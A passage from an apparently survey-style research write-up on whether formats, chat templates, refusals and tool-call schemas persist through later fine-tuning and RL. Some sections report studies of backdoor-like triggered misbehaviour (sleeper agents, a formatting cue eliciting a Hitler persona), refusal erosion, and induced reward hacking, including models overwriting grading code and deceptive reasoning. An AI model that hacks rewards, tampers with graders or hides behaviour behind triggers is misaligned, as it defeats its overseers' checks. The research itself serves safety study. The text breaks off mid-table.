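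The same RL led to opposite formats because the pretraining data differed, which is path dependence. Chance is a less likely explanation because each model ended up with the same format when GRPO replaced PPO. The result is not evidence of lock-in, because Zhao and colleagues did not try to move the second model back to TinyGSM, and a few hundred supervised examples might have been enough to do so. The cause is also unclear. A format that the model has trained on more might improve faster once RL begins, but the experiment did not test this.

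Model size also affected which format the model adopted during RL. The 1B model trained on all three collections moved to prose, although at the start prose was its rarest format and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. With a mixture of TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, RL led the 150M model to the TinyGSM format but the 1B model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to solve problems in prose, while the smaller one depends on simple, predictable code. A developer who tested a format on a small model could therefore choose one that RL would remove from the large model.

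GRPO also converged on one format, but less steadily than PPO. In one run, the model was moving towards prose when it suddenly switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy dropped before recovering. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, GRPO converged fully, whereas PPO had kept some prose. Zhao and colleagues say this is probably because their GRPO code puts the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code subtracts it from the reward. A developer therefore can't predict from the coefficient alone how well the penalty will protect a format.

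The format shifted least under expert iteration, in which the model answers each problem 64 times and the researchers fine-tune the original base model on the distinct correct answers. They then repeat the process with the new model's answers. After three rounds, the 150M model still had no strong preference for one format. Zhao and colleagues think that returning to the same base model each time slowed the change. Learning was also slower. A model trained with eight passes over TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

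A smaller result from Zhao and colleagues concerns something closer to a pure convention. They pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, so there was no rival format. Each TinyGSM function begins with a comment that repeats the question. Before RL, the model enclosed this comment in a mixture of two quotation styles, and during RL it settled on one. The style does not affect what the code computes, so the reward did not directly favour either. This looks like the drift towards the more common option that Sinha and colleagues derived. But the model was also becoming more accurate, and the style it settled on may simply have been part of a pattern that produced better code.

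### When a rare form wins

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) started from a much smaller share than 28%. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions with reasoning between two thinking markers. They kept the reasoning in only 5% of the examples. In the rest, they left nothing between the markers, and the answer came immediately after.

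With SFT alone, the model's accuracy improved but levelled off below that of a model that had seen the reasoning in every example. Tsilivis and colleagues then ran GRPO with a reward for correct answers in the specified format. The model soon matched the accuracy of the one trained with reasoning in every example, even when RL began after a single epoch of SFT. Its early responses were mostly short, but later ones consistently included reasoning like that in the rare examples.

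They explain the mechanism with a simpler task, which is to multiply a string of numbers that are each +1 or −1. A long response works through the string one number at a time and, once learned, is always right. A short response is a guess and is right half the time. If p is the share of long responses and each round of training keeps only correct ones, the next share is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

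The odds of a long response therefore double in every round. Starting from 5%, the share of long responses reaches about 30% after three rounds and 46% after four. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, long responses become the most likely output once their share passes one third.

For RL to help, the model must already be able to carry out the rare form, and having examples of it in the training data is not enough. In another experiment, small models were trained from scratch to multiply two seven-digit numbers, with worked steps in 10% of the examples. The models did not learn to carry out the long form in any of the three runs, and RL could not help. Starting RL too early on the sign-multiplication task had a similar result, with responses sometimes growing longer without becoming correct.

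The reward required the specified format. The thinking markers surrounded both the long and the empty form, and only the text between them changed.

### When earlier fine-tuning narrows the choice

Earlier SFT can also make useful responses harder to find during RL. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on ten base models without SFT, then tested the effect of adding a conventional SFT stage first. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions and started RL from the checkpoints at 100 and 500 SFT steps.

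The fine-tuned models were more accurate at first but reached a lower maximum than the base model under the same RL, and the model with 500 steps of SFT did worse than the one with 100. When RL started from the base model, the share of responses showing behaviours such as verifying a result or going back to try another approach rose from almost zero to about half. Both SFT checkpoints reached lower levels of verification. Zeng and colleagues conclude that SFT on short solutions restricts exploration, and they report a similar pattern with general SFT data.

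Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, reached the opposite conclusion about SFT. They ran the same RL on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the instruct model, which Alibaba had already post-trained. After RL on programming problems, the instruct model scored 84.15% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 80.49% for the base model. On logic puzzles, it scored 99.14%, compared with 94.29% for the base model.

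The two results may be compatible. Zeng and colleagues used only short solutions for SFT, which made long, self-checking responses rarer and gave RL fewer of them to reinforce. Alibaba's post-training was much broader. The experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues suggests that even a 5% share of long responses can be enough to keep them available for RL to reinforce. The amount of SFT may matter less than whether its examples preserve the behaviour that RL should later reinforce. Nobody has tested this directly on these models, which also differ in size and family.

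### Rewarding the format itself

A strict grader can make a model switch to a new format only if the model already uses it sometimes. Zeng and colleagues compared their usual reward, which depended only on the answer, with one that gave −1 to any response that did not put its final answer in a LaTeX box, a standard way to mark a mathematical result. With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely followed the format at first, produced longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. The penalty had applied to many correct solutions because of their presentation. Qwen-2.5-7B could already follow the format, but it too became less accurate later in training, and its responses became much shorter.

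Li and colleagues translated a set of mathematics questions into Chinese and found that the model still reasoned in English. They then used a strict format reward, given only when the answer was correct and the whole response was in Chinese. The model learned to reason in Chinese, but its accuracy remained consistently below that of the model trained in English.

The default to English is a habit that persists because the reward does not discourage it. Removing it took only one extra condition in the reward, but the resulting model was worse at mathematics. Some of that gap may come from the machine translation or from having less Chinese mathematics in pretraining, rather than from the change of language itself.

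### RL that repairs a template mismatch

The experiments described so far mostly involved formats in the model's own output. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed the template around the question. The title refers to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by running RL on a base model without SFT.

The experiments used three prompt formats. The R1 template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in plain words and asks for reasoning and an answer inside separate pairs of tags. The Qwen template uses chat markers and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The third format is the question alone, without a template.

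Before RL, the choice of template made a large difference. The table gives average scores across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | No template | Qwen template | R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 | 24.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2 | 26.5 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because Alibaba had pretrained them on questions joined directly to answers. The R1 template did help the Llama and DeepSeek base models, making them more likely to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

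Liu and colleagues then ran RL on the 1.5B model under each template, without a KL penalty. All three versions reached about 40%, despite starting at 33.1%, 24.2% and 7.9%. Of these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that later training can remove an initial mismatch.

Liu and colleagues found that, under the R1 template, the model needed a broad set of training questions and levelled off at a lower score when the set was narrow. The broadest set had 57,000 questions from several sources, and the narrowest had 2,000 basic arithmetic problems. Under the Qwen template, the best final result came from training on GSM8K, whose 8,000 questions are much easier than the test benchmarks. They infer that RL mainly reinforces reasoning the model already does well when the template suits it, while a model with a mismatched template has to relearn more of that reasoning from the training questions.

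The comparison covers only one 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics. Liu and colleagues did not include the 7B model, which would have been a harder test because it scores zero under the R1 template, leaving RL with few successes to reinforce. They also did not report how much more RL the mismatched model needed to catch up, or whether the trained models could still answer well under the other templates. The result shows that retraining can work, but it does not establish that the initial template had no drawbacks or no lasting effect.

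The R1 template was also mainly a convention for formatting the input. RL under this template rewarded any response that contained the correct final answer, so the model did not have to adopt the R1 tags to earn the reward.

### Testing under a different template

Li and colleagues did test their models outside the training template. They used the R1 template to train both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The reward did not check the format. They evaluated each model under the R1 template, the Qwen template and a blank one. The table gives percentage accuracy on the training puzzles, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

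| Model after RL | Test template | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | R1 | 94.29 | 68.40 | 51.80 |
| Base | Qwen | 94.00 | 69.20 | 64.40 |
| Base | Blank | 31.29 | 72.80 | 3.00 |
| Instruct | R1 | 99.14 | 73.20 | 62.80 |
| Instruct | Qwen | 62.71 | 1.80 | 42.60 |
| Instruct | Blank | 41.57 | 3.20 | 1.60 |

The instruct model's 1.80% on mathematics under the Qwen template is striking, because that template is the default for many models in its family. Taken at face value, the score would mean that RL under a new template wiped out the model's ability to work under its familiar one, which is the opposite of early conventions persisting.

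Li and colleagues give no scores under the Qwen template from before RL, so we cannot tell how much of the drop RL caused. The score may also reflect how the model presented its answers more than its mathematical ability. The test question asks for the answer inside a pair of tags, whereas the Qwen template asks for a box. The same model still solved 62.71% of the puzzles under that template. A grader that checks only one place for the answer could miss many correct solutions.

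The base model was much less sensitive to the change from the R1 template to the Qwen template, and it did better on programming with Qwen's. So matching the training template is usually the safest choice for a test, but it doesn't always give the highest score.

RL on one kind of task can also affect how a model formats its answers to other tasks. After Li and colleagues trained the base model on code, its score on MATH500 fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. They attribute the drop partly to the rigid structure of the code data, which made answers to other tasks harder to extract. The instruct model improved from 69% to 72% after the same training, perhaps because its earlier SFT had made its answer format more stable.

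### Separating template effects from new ability

RL under a template that suppresses a model's abilities may appear to teach abilities the model already had. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, measured this effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with separate thinking and non-thinking modes. The non-thinking template inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model then tends to answer briefly.

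They trained the model on mathematics for 100 steps under the non-thinking template, then tested it under both templates. Its accuracy on the harder problems changed as follows:

| Test template | Before RL | After RL | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 25.8% | 62.9% | 37.0 |
| Thinking | 61.4% | 68.6% | 7.2 |

Turning on the thinking template without any training gave almost the same accuracy as 100 steps of RL with the non-thinking template. The comparison is imperfect because responses under the thinking template could be twice as long, but most of the apparent gain under the non-thinking template was probably the return of a suppressed habit. The remaining gain of 7.2 points also carried over to a template that RL had not used, unlike the instruct model's results in Li and colleagues' test, perhaps because the two Qwen3 templates differ mainly in an empty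 block.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the habit in the model's weights. Before RL, they used the model's own responses, without any correct answers, to find six directions in which small changes to the weights affect the output most. They then split the weight change from 40 steps of RL into the part along those six directions and the rest.

RL raised accuracy on held-out problems from 44.0% to 70.4%. The part of the change along the six directions alone raised accuracy by 15.7 points, about 60% of the total gain, and accounted for nearly all the growth in response length. The rest of the change alone raised accuracy by 7.5 points and lengthened responses only modestly. A single shift along the most sensitive direction, with no reward or RL, raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made responses 4.2 times as long, although Lin and colleagues had set the size of the shift from an RL run.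 Random shifts of the same size changed accuracy by only about one point.

The 60% figure applies only to this model under this template. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no thinking mode to suppress, the six directions contributed less than the rest of the change. The division also doesn't cleanly separate old habits from new learning. When Lin and colleagues blocked the six directions during training, RL still gained 15.6 points and lengthened the responses in other ways. Many of their finer measurements come from a single run.

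Their analysis helps explain the R1-Zero experiment. RL with the R1 template raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 7.9 to about 40, but the model had already scored 33.1 with no template. About 25 of the 32 points gained therefore only restored its earlier performance. RL corrected the mismatch easily at least partly because the model already had the ability.

The restored habit sometimes broke another format. On GSM8K, Lin and colleagues required a particular marker before the final answer. The part of the weight change along the six directions made responses about three times as long and cut accuracy by nearly half when the marker was required, but it improved accuracy when the grader accepted answers in other forms. The RL had used a different set of problems and had not rewarded or punished the marker, so a convention can weaken as a side effect of unrelated training.

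### Why answer formats are only a proxy

These experiments are about how a model presents its solution or how a template presents the question. Turn markers and role labels differ from both in ways that affect the result.

The most important difference is the reward. Writing a solution as code or prose changes how likely it is to be correct, so a grader that checks only the answer still rewards one format more often. The choice of token that ends a turn does not affect that grader's score. RL would therefore probably replace a turn marker less readily than the rapid takeovers in *Echo Chamber* suggest. The quotation styles are a closer comparison, but the model already used both regularly at the start.

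Another difference is that the winning formats in these experiments were common enough at the start for RL to sample easily, even the one that started at 5% in the Llama experiment, whereas another template's turn marker may be too rare for RL to find.

The order of learning also differs, because Zhao and colleagues mixed all three formats into the same pretraining run, so no format was learned before the others. Their experiment shows that the content of earlier training can determine which format dominates after RL, but it doesn't show that the format learned first has an advantage. Testing that would require teaching two models the same two templates in opposite orders and then giving both the same RL.

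The user and system labels are input conventions, so changing them most resembles the template swap by Liu and colleagues. But solving a mathematics problem does not require the model to decide whose instructions to follow. The training questions contained no web pages with hidden commands and no conflicts between a developer and a user, so a model that ranked tool results above the system message would have earned the same reward as one that ranked them correctly.

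## Experiments on whether trained-in behaviour survives later training

Researchers have also studied whether trained-in behaviours other than answer formats, such as refusing harmful requests, survive later training with a different aim. Few of these experiments changed a chat template, so most apply to formatting and role conventions only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some cases than in others.

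### Models that look alike and then diverge

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports the most direct test of path dependence. The researchers copied a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, into six branches after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained each branch on 500 million more tokens from a single source. The six sources were ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI governance, and safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

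All later training was identical. SFT used 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Preference training then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to 60,000 pairs of answers. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability, with the safety branch refusing slightly less often. DPO aimed at helpfulness then reduced refusals in both branches, but by different amounts. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

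| Harmful requests | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

A copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points. The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety branch probably learned more than refusal phrases. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because that text had nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch.

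Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the branch trained on it first. The larger drop was similar to that in branches trained only on web text. The later material had the stronger influence here, which counts against the idea that whatever a model learns first lasts longest.

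RL had a similar effect to DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. The web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the web branch lost 18.2 points and the safety branch lost 10.5. The DPO result also held for Pythia-1B, a model from another family. Its web branch lost 25.3 points and its safety branch lost 10.5, although the two branches were less evenly matched after SFT.

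The effect faded as the extra text became a smaller share of the model's training. At a checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens, the 500 million extra tokens were about 1% of the earlier training, and the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. At 504 billion tokens, it preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across three runs, so the effect may have been zero. At 4 trillion tokens, it preserved about half a point. With the starting checkpoint fixed, the effect was clear with 50 million extra tokens and almost absent with 5 million.

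This is path dependence, and tests after SFT did not reveal it. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much training would restore the lost refusals, so the result is not evidence of lock-in. The surviving behaviour was also fairly crude, since the safety branch refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two branches' answers.

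All the branches used the same chat template, so the experiment did not test a change of convention. The convention most comparable to refusal in this experiment is the instruction hierarchy. Neither DPO nor the arithmetic reward targeted refusal, and much ordinary RL does not test conflicts between roles. Such RL could therefore weaken a model's adherence to the hierarchy as a side effect, by an amount that depends on the model's training history. Turn markers are less likely to weaken this way because they appear in every training conversation, so each later stage reinforces them.

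### How much a model needs to learn a new behaviour

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 examples. They argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that post-training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a developer should be able to replace a model's chat format by training it on another small set of examples.

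Later work supports the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis's claim about format better than its other claims. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that when models learned mathematics and multi-step reasoning, improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples. Task performance kept rising as a power of the number of examples, mainly because the models reasoned better.

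The original hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, which made it hard to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

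The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so every measurement is an upper bound.

On GSM8K, none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best score took much longer programs. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 needed about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and about 3 megabytes for IFEval, a test of instruction-following that software can check. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. Part of that reduction may have occurred because the model's post-training included the training data for both tests.

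The same measure could show whether an old convention makes a new one harder to learn. When T is the task of writing valid calls in a new tool syntax, the old syntax interferes only if C is larger for a model that already knows the old syntax than for its base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their results suggest that post-training usually makes a model easier to adapt, at least when the new task does not conflict with the old one.

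These experiments measure how quickly a model acquires a new behaviour, but they do not show what happens to the old behaviour or whether the new one would survive further training.

### Drift back towards earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that small amounts of post-training are easy to undo because pretraining used so much more data. They call this elasticity. Their theorem treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Suppose that a model fits a large dataset D₁ and a much smaller dataset D₂, and that a still smaller dataset D₃ then disturbs it. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂. Then

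dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|,

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If D₁ is 10,000 times as large as D₂, the fit to D₂ gets worse roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. It predicts that the larger dataset will have more influence on the model's behaviour, whether it came first or last. It also assumes a particular distribution of responses within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

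In the first of two tests, researchers saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target responses, so part of the difference may reflect how predictable those responses were.

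In the other test, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

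A chat model that reverted to its pretraining behaviour would keep generating text past the end of its answer, not switch to the first chat template it learned. Elasticity would favour an old template over a new one only if the old one had much more post-training data behind it. If a developer trained a model on a million examples of one tool syntax, then on a thousand examples of its replacement, and then on something unrelated, the new syntax might weaken first. Using the new syntax throughout the unrelated training should prevent that, because the training would keep adding examples of it. Ji and colleagues did not test either case.

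Released models show less drift than these experiments might suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a training stage. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before the stage but incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Most stages caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate meant between 10% and 20% of questions). Forgetting was generally lower in larger models.

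Harmon and colleagues make one observation about conventions, which is that models given extra pretraining on code or mathematics followed formats and role-specific instructions less reliably. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, sometimes with the answer inside it. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the models could still use the expected format. Harmon and colleagues found this by reading outputs and do not report how often it happened. It fits the expectation that a convention weakens when a long stage of training contains few conversations.

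### Behaviour tied to a cue

A behaviour can also survive because later training never presents the situation that sets it off. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave badly in response to hidden triggers, and found that this behaviour could persist through safety training. More recent work shows that a model can also pick up cues that nobody intended, including formatting.

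Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions. But when a system prompt told it to put its answer in a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were still bad, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Most of these bad answers came from two of the eight test questions.

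Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run tied the bad behaviour to the cue much more strongly than sequential training did. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. The low rate after sequential training suggests that the later conversations also weakened the cued behaviour, even though ordinary chat seldom resembles a Python template.

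Another of their experiments used a formatting instruction as the cue, which looks more like a chat convention. The training data contained 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler, alongside 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 also asked for the answer between a start tag and an end tag. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked for the tags and behaved normally otherwise.

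Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this by training with a system prompt that explained the odd behaviour. Most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler almost every time when given that prompt, but rarely or never without it. Some models also made the claim when given prompts that shared only a few words with the original, or even one with the opposite meaning.

Training on a model's own responses may weaken such links. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then asked it the standard questions under the exact training prompt. It gave bad answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also stopped related prompts from triggering the behaviour at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, but Qwen3-32B did not. RL trains on the model's own responses too, though these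 experiments used SFT on a filtered set of them.

A chat template is present in every conversation that trains a chat model, so it could act as a cue of the same kind. If a developer changes the template and then corrects an unwanted behaviour under the new one, the behaviour might come back when old software sends a conversation in the old format. Tests in the new format would miss it. The experiments make this plausible, but none of them replaced role markers. Given the 0.41% figure, any behaviour that remains after a large amount of corrective training may be rare.

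### Fine-tuning under one template and testing under another

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K under one prompt template and tested it under others. They measured its accuracy on GSM8K's word problems and the share of its answers to 400 direct requests for harmful help that GPT-4 judged very harmful.

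Three of the templates put Llama's instruction markers around the question. The plain template added nothing else. The second also used the wording of Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and the third put Meta's recommended safety prompt first. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the rate of harmful answers, both as percentages.

| Training template | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
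|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.32 / 2.75 | 20.62 / 4.75 | 6.52 / 0.00 |
| Plain | 33.39 / 11.00 | 24.74 / 20.50 | 30.00 / 1.08 |
| Alpaca wording | 15.57 / 8.08 | 33.08 / 46.42 | 21.76 / 1.00 |
| Safety prompt | 31.59 / 6.83 | 31.01 / 18.92 | 33.51 / 18.08 |

Accuracy was highest when the training and test templates matched. A mismatch could leave the model less accurate than before fine-tuning. Training with the Alpaca wording lowered its accuracy under the plain template from 20.32% to 15.57%. In a version of the experiment without the instruction markers, training with the Alpaca wording lowered accuracy under a minimal text template from 15.31% to 6.06%.

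The loss of safety also depended on the template. When the model was trained and tested with the safety prompt, its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 18.08%, although the training data was only mathematics. When it was trained with the plain template and given the safety prompt only in testing, the rate was 1.08%, and it kept most of its gain in accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 27% with the safety prompt in both training and testing and 4.5% with it only in testing.

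Stopping the training early did not balance accuracy and safety as well. Adding 2,483 refusal examples brought harmful answers close to zero on similar requests, but helped less when Lyu and colleagues hid a harmful request at the end of a mathematics problem. In that test, 12% of answers were harmful when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, compared with 4% when it was used only in testing.

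These results are the closest in this group to a change of chat convention. They show that fine-tuning can tie both a skill and a loss of safety to the template in use, so a developer who changes the template should repeat the safety tests as well as the capability tests. However, the grid mostly varied the words around the question and kept the instruction markers, except in the text-only templates. Removing the markers raised harmful answers from 2.75% to 11.75% even before fine-tuning, so some of the model's refusals already depended on them. *As a Language Model (2026)* makes a similar comparison and finds that turning the chat template on or off also changes how a model refers to itself.

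Lyu and colleagues did not try to train the missing skill into the second template. Poor transfer means a developer may need to do some retraining, but the experiment does not show how much. They also do not know why a safety prompt remains effective when it was not used in fine-tuning.

### Removing a tendency that earlier training induced

Retraining can remove most of an earlier tendency if it acts on that behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained pretrained models on invented documents about Claude (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but contained no examples of it. In a small Claude model, Haiku, this set raised reward hacking on generated tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%. A second set, which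 described Claude as never reward hacking, lowered it to 2.9%.

Hu and colleagues then gave the models RL that rewarded only the format of their answers, and the induced tendencies remained. The model trained on the first set of documents tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. By contrast, when the trained-in behaviour is a convention, the later reward usually depends on the content of answers and not on their format.

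More realistic post-training had a much larger effect. SFT on assistant conversations and RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers each reduced attempts to overwrite the grader to zero or nearly zero, and removed almost all the increase in deceptive behaviour. In one version of the RL, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

Weaker effects survived, such as small differences in how readily models agreed with a user's politics. These effects were generally larger after RL than after SFT, which Hu and colleagues attribute to SFT's use of responses the model did not generate. They tested SFT and RL separately and expect that using both in sequence, as developers usually do, would remove more of the effects.

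In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first used SFT to reduce reward-seeking to very low levels, then trained the models with a toy form of RL that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked rewards more afterwards, but those trained earlier on the documents describing Claude as a reward hacker showed much more reward-seeking than the rest. The earlier training had left a difference that was hard to see until RL rewarded the behaviour.

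An old tool syntax might behave similarly. SFT could remove it from ordinary outputs, yet later RL in an environment that accepted both the old and new syntax might elicit it more readily than in a model that had never learned it. Hu and colleagues used a large amount of training text, between 92 million and 150 million tokens of invented documents, and studied a tendency spread across many situations. A tool syntax is narrower, so their results do not predict how much of it would remain.

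### How much SFT and RL change inside a model

Differences inside the model may help explain why RL preserved more of the induced tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues argued in *RL's Razor* that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the same contrast between RL and SFT in models' internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with RL that rewarded correct final answers.

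They compared each trained model with its base using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of both models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a set of weights for reconstructing the base model's activity and another for the trained model's. The score

‖W_trained‖ / ( ‖W_base‖ + ‖W_trained‖ )

is 0.5 when a feature matters equally to both. It approaches 1 when the feature belongs to the trained model alone, and 0 when it belongs only to the base.

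Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features with scores above 0.8 and left a noticeable number near zero, which means it added new features and dropped some old ones. RL produced few at either extreme. Many of the 50 most distinctive features from early in SFT were still among the top 50 later on, while under RL the list kept changing until near the end. Shi and colleagues found the same patterns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

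The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on MATH500, with 69.2% after SFT and 71.4% after RL. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. But Harmon and colleagues found that SFT and RL on reasoning caused similar amounts of forgetting in released models. Those models differed in their data and recipes, so Shi and colleagues' comparison better isolates the difference between SFT and RL, while Harmon and colleagues' covers more of what developers do.

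This evidence favours SFT for a developer who wants to replace a convention. SFT changes more of the model and can suppress existing features, whereas RL is more likely to leave them in place and use them less. However, SFT may also damage unrelated abilities. Shi and colleagues did not identify any features for turn markers or tool syntax, so it is still unknown whether SFT would remove those.

The amount of weight change is also a poor guide to which behaviours survive. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, but one branch lost a third more of its refusals than the other. This measurement came from a single run, and their attempts to find the cause in the model's internal activity were inconclusive.

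## Experiments that change tool-call formats after training

Tool calls offer a more direct test of whether early conventions persist than refusals or answer styles do. A researcher can keep a task and its software fixed, change only the tool schema (the names, arguments and grouping of the tools a model may call), and see whether a trained agent follows the new one. The experiment changes an input convention, the schema, and observes the effect on an output convention, the calls.

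### Renaming tools and regrouping them

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained agents on one schema and tested them on two others. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. Every possible action became a tool call. The table shows the call for walking to a drawer in each schema.

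| Schema | Tools | Call |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 13, with short verbs as names | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| v1.1 | The same 13, with new names for tools and arguments | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| v2.0 | The renamed tools, combined into five | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

A call in the wrong schema had no effect except to return an error message.

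Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents on v1.0 for 500 steps under three harnesses. They used either GRPO or GiGPO, a variant that also assigns credit to individual steps. The low-information harness gives a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also lists, at every step, the tools that would work then. The high-information harness adds longer descriptions of when each tool works and the name of the object the agent is carrying.

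The table gives the 7B model's success rate on 274 test tasks, as a percentage. Each agent kept the harness it had trained with.

| Training on v1.0 | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
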